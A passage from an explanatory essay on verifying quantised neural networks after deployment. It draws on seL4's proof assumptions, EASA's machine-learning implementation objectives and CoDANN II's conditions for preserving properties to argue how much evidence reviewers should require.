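- **Hardware.** The chip must behave as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering.
- **Hardware management.** The code must handle caches and address-translation buffers correctly.
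- **Start-up code.** About 1,200 lines run before the state in which the proof begins.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved conditions under which memory behaves normally for the microkernel, but the proof assistant does not force them to list every necessary condition.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved.
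- **Side channels.** The proof of confidentiality covers only the channels in the formal model, which leaves out timing.

The list also shows where an assumption applies. The one about side channels affects confidentiality but not functional correctness. On platforms with binary verification, users don't have to trust the compiler if they build with the right settings.

The seL4 Foundation argues that such assumptions are not defects, because a short, complete list lets people concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. Its own record supports this. *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, while developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation is describing its own product,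 but Yang and colleagues and Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested other people's verified software. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, some to check the assumed parts and others to check whether the specification describes what users want.

A project on quantised attention could publish a list like this on one page. The list would include the weight-loading routine, the compiler, the GPU kernels and the cache-management code, along with the properties that depend on each.

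### What aviation guidance asks about the deployed model

Aviation regulators have had to decide what happens to a property when engineers convert a trained network into the version that flies. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper calls the converted version the inference model. Four of its objectives bear directly on the implementation gap:

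| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation after training, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
| IMP-06 | Verify that none of these steps has adversely altered the defined properties of the model |
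| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries |

Two of EASA's expectations would have helped in the invented audit. For IMP-06, EASA expects applicants to start by listing the properties that must be preserved. "Preserves model outputs" would fail at this step because it gives no tolerance. For IMP-04, applicants should also record and validate the assumptions behind each conversion, and that record should have included the mismatched scales.

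IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. When an approved network moves to a new platform, the applicant has to address the implementation objectives again, but EASA expects no change to the training objectives. A test report from one chip therefore does not automatically apply to another.

The concept paper does not require a proof that extends to the hardware. It says that IMP-06 is expected to require specific methods, such as formal ones, but that formal methods for checking robustness currently seem limited to local evaluations, meaning the surroundings of particular inputs. It also says that existing hardware guidance does not account for GPU features such as non-deterministic pipelining, and that regulators will have to develop specific guidance.

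Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, are more precise about what "preserved" can mean. They list several conditions, from strongest to weakest. Let f be the trained model and g the converted one:

1. g(x) = f(x) for every input x.
2. The distance between g(x) and f(x) is below a fixed ε for every x.
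3. The outputs are equal with high probability, or close on average, over the inputs expected in operation.

A project can also aim to carry over one named property: if f has it, so does g.

If two versions of a network give equal outputs for every input, every property proved of one also holds for the other, but quantisation usually rules out such equality. If their outputs always differ by at most a fixed ε, properties that hold with enough margin are preserved, such as a prediction with a large lead over the alternatives. Outputs that are close on average support claims about average performance, but not about any particular input. In the invented audit, the abstract suggests equality. A useful bound extended to the whole model would give a fixed ε, while the 188 matching answers are evidence only about average behaviour.

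When none of these conditions can be proved, Cima and colleagues suggest establishing the property directly on the converted model. For a statistical guarantee of accuracy, engineers can measure the error on the deployed platform and apply the theory to that measurement, without tracing every step from training. The theory is about a mathematical function, so it still assumes that the program computes this function, apart from rounding errors that the guarantee allows for.

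Neither document is binding. EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of objectives, and Cima and colleagues' report disclaims any expectations about certification. The formal rules are still in progress. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a proposal that opened for three months of consultation, with a second planned for 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said in August 2025 that they aimed to publish ED-324, an industry standard on the same subject, in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft. A claim that a network "meets aviation standards for machine learning" should therefore name the document, the version and the objectives.

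### The opposite mistake

A reviewer can also ask for too much. Even seL4 depends on assumptions about its hardware, and the seL4 Foundation points out that no proof can remove every assumption about the physical world. A rule that accepted only proofs extending down to the chip would reject every project described so far, including Microsoft's cryptographic code and Murray's rounding-aware certificates.

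A limited theorem is useful if it is described accurately. Guo's two-weight counterexample involves no deployed code, yet it refutes a published guarantee. If a formula is false in exact arithmetic, it gives no reason to trust a program that computes it, so finding the mistake at that stage avoids testing the program against the wrong target.

A theorem can also specify an interface, an agreement about what each side must provide. If a formal definition of attention includes the mask, the author of a GPU kernel knows which tokens to exclude and a tester knows what to compare. George and colleagues describe their GPU routines as "runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". Readers can tell from that label that the routines need tests, and testers can get the expected results from the definition.

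A conditional theorem can still be complete. Mickus and Petkevičius give full credit to a proof of "if H, then C" when the source makes the same conditional claim, as with an optimisation bound that openly assumes a convex function. It would be a fault to make a stronger assumption in Lean than in the paper without disclosing it. By the same reasoning, the authors in the invented audit could keep their theorem unchanged and correct the abstract. The theorem's vacuous bound is not evidence against their program.

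### How large a gap is acceptable

How much evidence a reviewer should ask for depends on whether anyone might tamper with the deployed system's inputs or weights and on how much harm a failure would cause.

If a company trained its own network and its users have no reason to attack it, tests on typical requests are relevant evidence. Faults that need an unlikely combination of rounding errors will rarely occur. A theorem in exact arithmetic, a tested GPU kernel and some monitoring may then be enough for a tool that drafts emails.

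The same tests are much weaker evidence when an attacker can choose the input. In the invented audit, 320 was the largest query value in the tests, but the program does not enforce it as a limit. An attacker who found a prompt with a value of 640 would double c. The reviewer should therefore require either a bound that holds for every permitted input, or a check in the program that computes c for each query and falls back to exact keys when c is too large.

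Untrusted weights need even more caution, because an attacker can build the gap into the network, as Murray did with the altered classifiers. A certificate for a downloaded network should account for rounding in the number format used in deployment, and someone should check that the server runs exactly those weights.

The more harm a failure can do, the rarer failures must be. For a service with a million requests a day, a failure rate below 0.3% still allows nearly 3,000 failures a day. This may be acceptable if a failure means that a user has to repeat a question. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, at 95% confidence, a team would need about three million independent runs without a failure. When a single failure can injure someone, it is usually more practical to prove a margin for error and then keep the implementation within it, as Teuber and colleagues did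 for their controllers.

The same gap can matter for one use and not for another. The seL4 proofs assume that devices with direct memory access behave well. On a system without such devices, the assumption makes no difference. If someone adds one, they must verify its driver before the proofs apply again. Likewise, 12 changed answers in 200 may be harmless if the 8-bit model summarises meeting notes and only the phrasing changed. If the model extracts drug doses from patient records, someone should examine all 12 before it goes into use.
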